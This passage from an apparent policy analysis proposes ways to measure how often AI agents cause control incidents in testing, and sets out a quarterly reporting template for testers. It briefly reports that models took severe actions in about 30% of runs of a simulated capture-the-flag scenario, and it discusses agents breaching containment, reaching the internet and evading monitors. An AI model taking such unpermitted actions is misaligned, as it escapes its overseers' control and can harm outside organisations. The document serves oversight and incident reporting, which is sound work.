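A fixed test measures the other part of the rate, how often a model misuses a way out when it has one. The nearest existing example is Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag scenario, in which the company's newest models took severe actions in roughly 30% of runs. Detecting a further fall to 20% would take about 290 runs per model, which is feasible in an ordinary round of testing.

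However, the scenario varies because the automated auditor adapts to each model. Anthropic expects the resulting rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. If Anthropic improved the auditor next year, a model that behaved just as well as Mythos 5.1 might get a worse score. Rerunning an old model alongside each new one would reveal such a change. If Mythos 5 scored 82% in September and 90% the following spring, the test would have become harder.

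Replaying old transcripts is more uniform, since every model starts from the same point. But the new model inherits a situation that another model created, so replays can show whether it will stop an attack already under way, but not how often it would start one. Anthropic's replays also mostly covered a single turn, and the company warns that they aren't necessarily a reliable guide to what a model would do if it began the task itself.

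An outside evaluator could also keep a second set of scenarios secret and use it only for comparison, so that developers can't train their models on it. Outsiders could build such a set with Petri, a public version of Anthropic's auditing tool, although the internal version can do more.

Of these designs, planted faults and a fixed test with a secret set look the most useful to start with. Together they cover the tester's defences and the model's behaviour, and neither requires waiting for an outsider to suffer a break-in. Staggered adoption gives better evidence about cause but requires testers to cooperate for a year or more.

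### What existing reporting schemes lack

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely largely on news reports. They are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they can't provide a rate, because news reports rarely include the number of runs that went well and the collections omit incidents that companies don't disclose. Willison's public log has the same limits.

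The October practices recommend that organisations report control incidents and near misses to the American centre, CAISSI, and to the NSA, after meeting any legal reporting duties. According to National Law Review's summary, these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised. This is a sensible basis for learning from individual cases, but the summary doesn't mention reporting the number of runs, which CAISSI would need to calculate an incident rate.

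Victims of cyber incidents can report them to CISA on a general form, which the agency updated in November to help analysts recognise related attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). That could be useful when one AI agent attacks several organisations that don't know about one another. Victims state on the form whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). They can do this without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent in somebody else's test, so CISA would need the developer's report to link the incident to the test.

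Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. A pending rule would require many operators of critical infrastructure to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October, a year after the legal deadline for completing it. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would set the same time limit for large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. Neither the rule nor the bill would provide a count of test runs in which no incident occurred.

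NIST has acknowledged part of the gap. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists information sharing as a subject for future work. Participants also wanted common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST may write separate guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, alongside its guidance on attacks.

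NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the same meeting, distinguishes continuously sharing safety knowledge from formally notifying a government body after a qualifying incident. Measuring an incident rate requires an arrangement between the two, in which a tester files regular reports even when nothing has gone wrong.

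### The minimum testers would have to report

A quarterly return could be short. The tester would break down the figures by model version and exercise, using codes instead of names if necessary.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of runs, total agent-hours and the spread of run lengths | Gives the denominators |
| Runs with internet access, whether intended or accidental | Separates open environments from agents that stray |
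| Which safeguards were off and which instructions set the scope | Allows like-for-like comparisons |
| Incidents and near misses, with the runs, actions and outsiders involved | Lets others recount them under a different definition |
| Time of the first breach, detection, shutdown and notification | Shows whether responses are getting faster |
| Who or what discovered each incident | Shows how many the tester's own monitors missed |
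| Share of runs reviewed, and the catch rate on planted faults | Corrects for how hard the tester looked |
| Dates when monitors, containment rules or exercises changed | Allows comparisons before and after each change |

A tester with no incidents would still have to fill in the other rows. Otherwise, a quarter with 100,000 runs without an incident would look the same as one in which the tester did no work or never examined its logs.

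Testers would also have to keep enough evidence for someone to check the return. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. The October practices therefore call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and for preserving rejected actions, which could help identify near misses. Randomly checking a few returns against those logs would discourage testers from leaving out awkward cases.

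Developers may object that the number of runs would show how close a model is to release, and lawyers may object to listing near misses that a victim could use in court. CAISSI could collect each developer's return in confidence and publish totals for the whole sector after a delay. A CISA programme that can protect voluntarily submitted information from disclosure could serve as a template. The totals would have to count runs with internet access separately, because otherwise a rise in harmless offline testing would make the sector's incident rate appear to fall.
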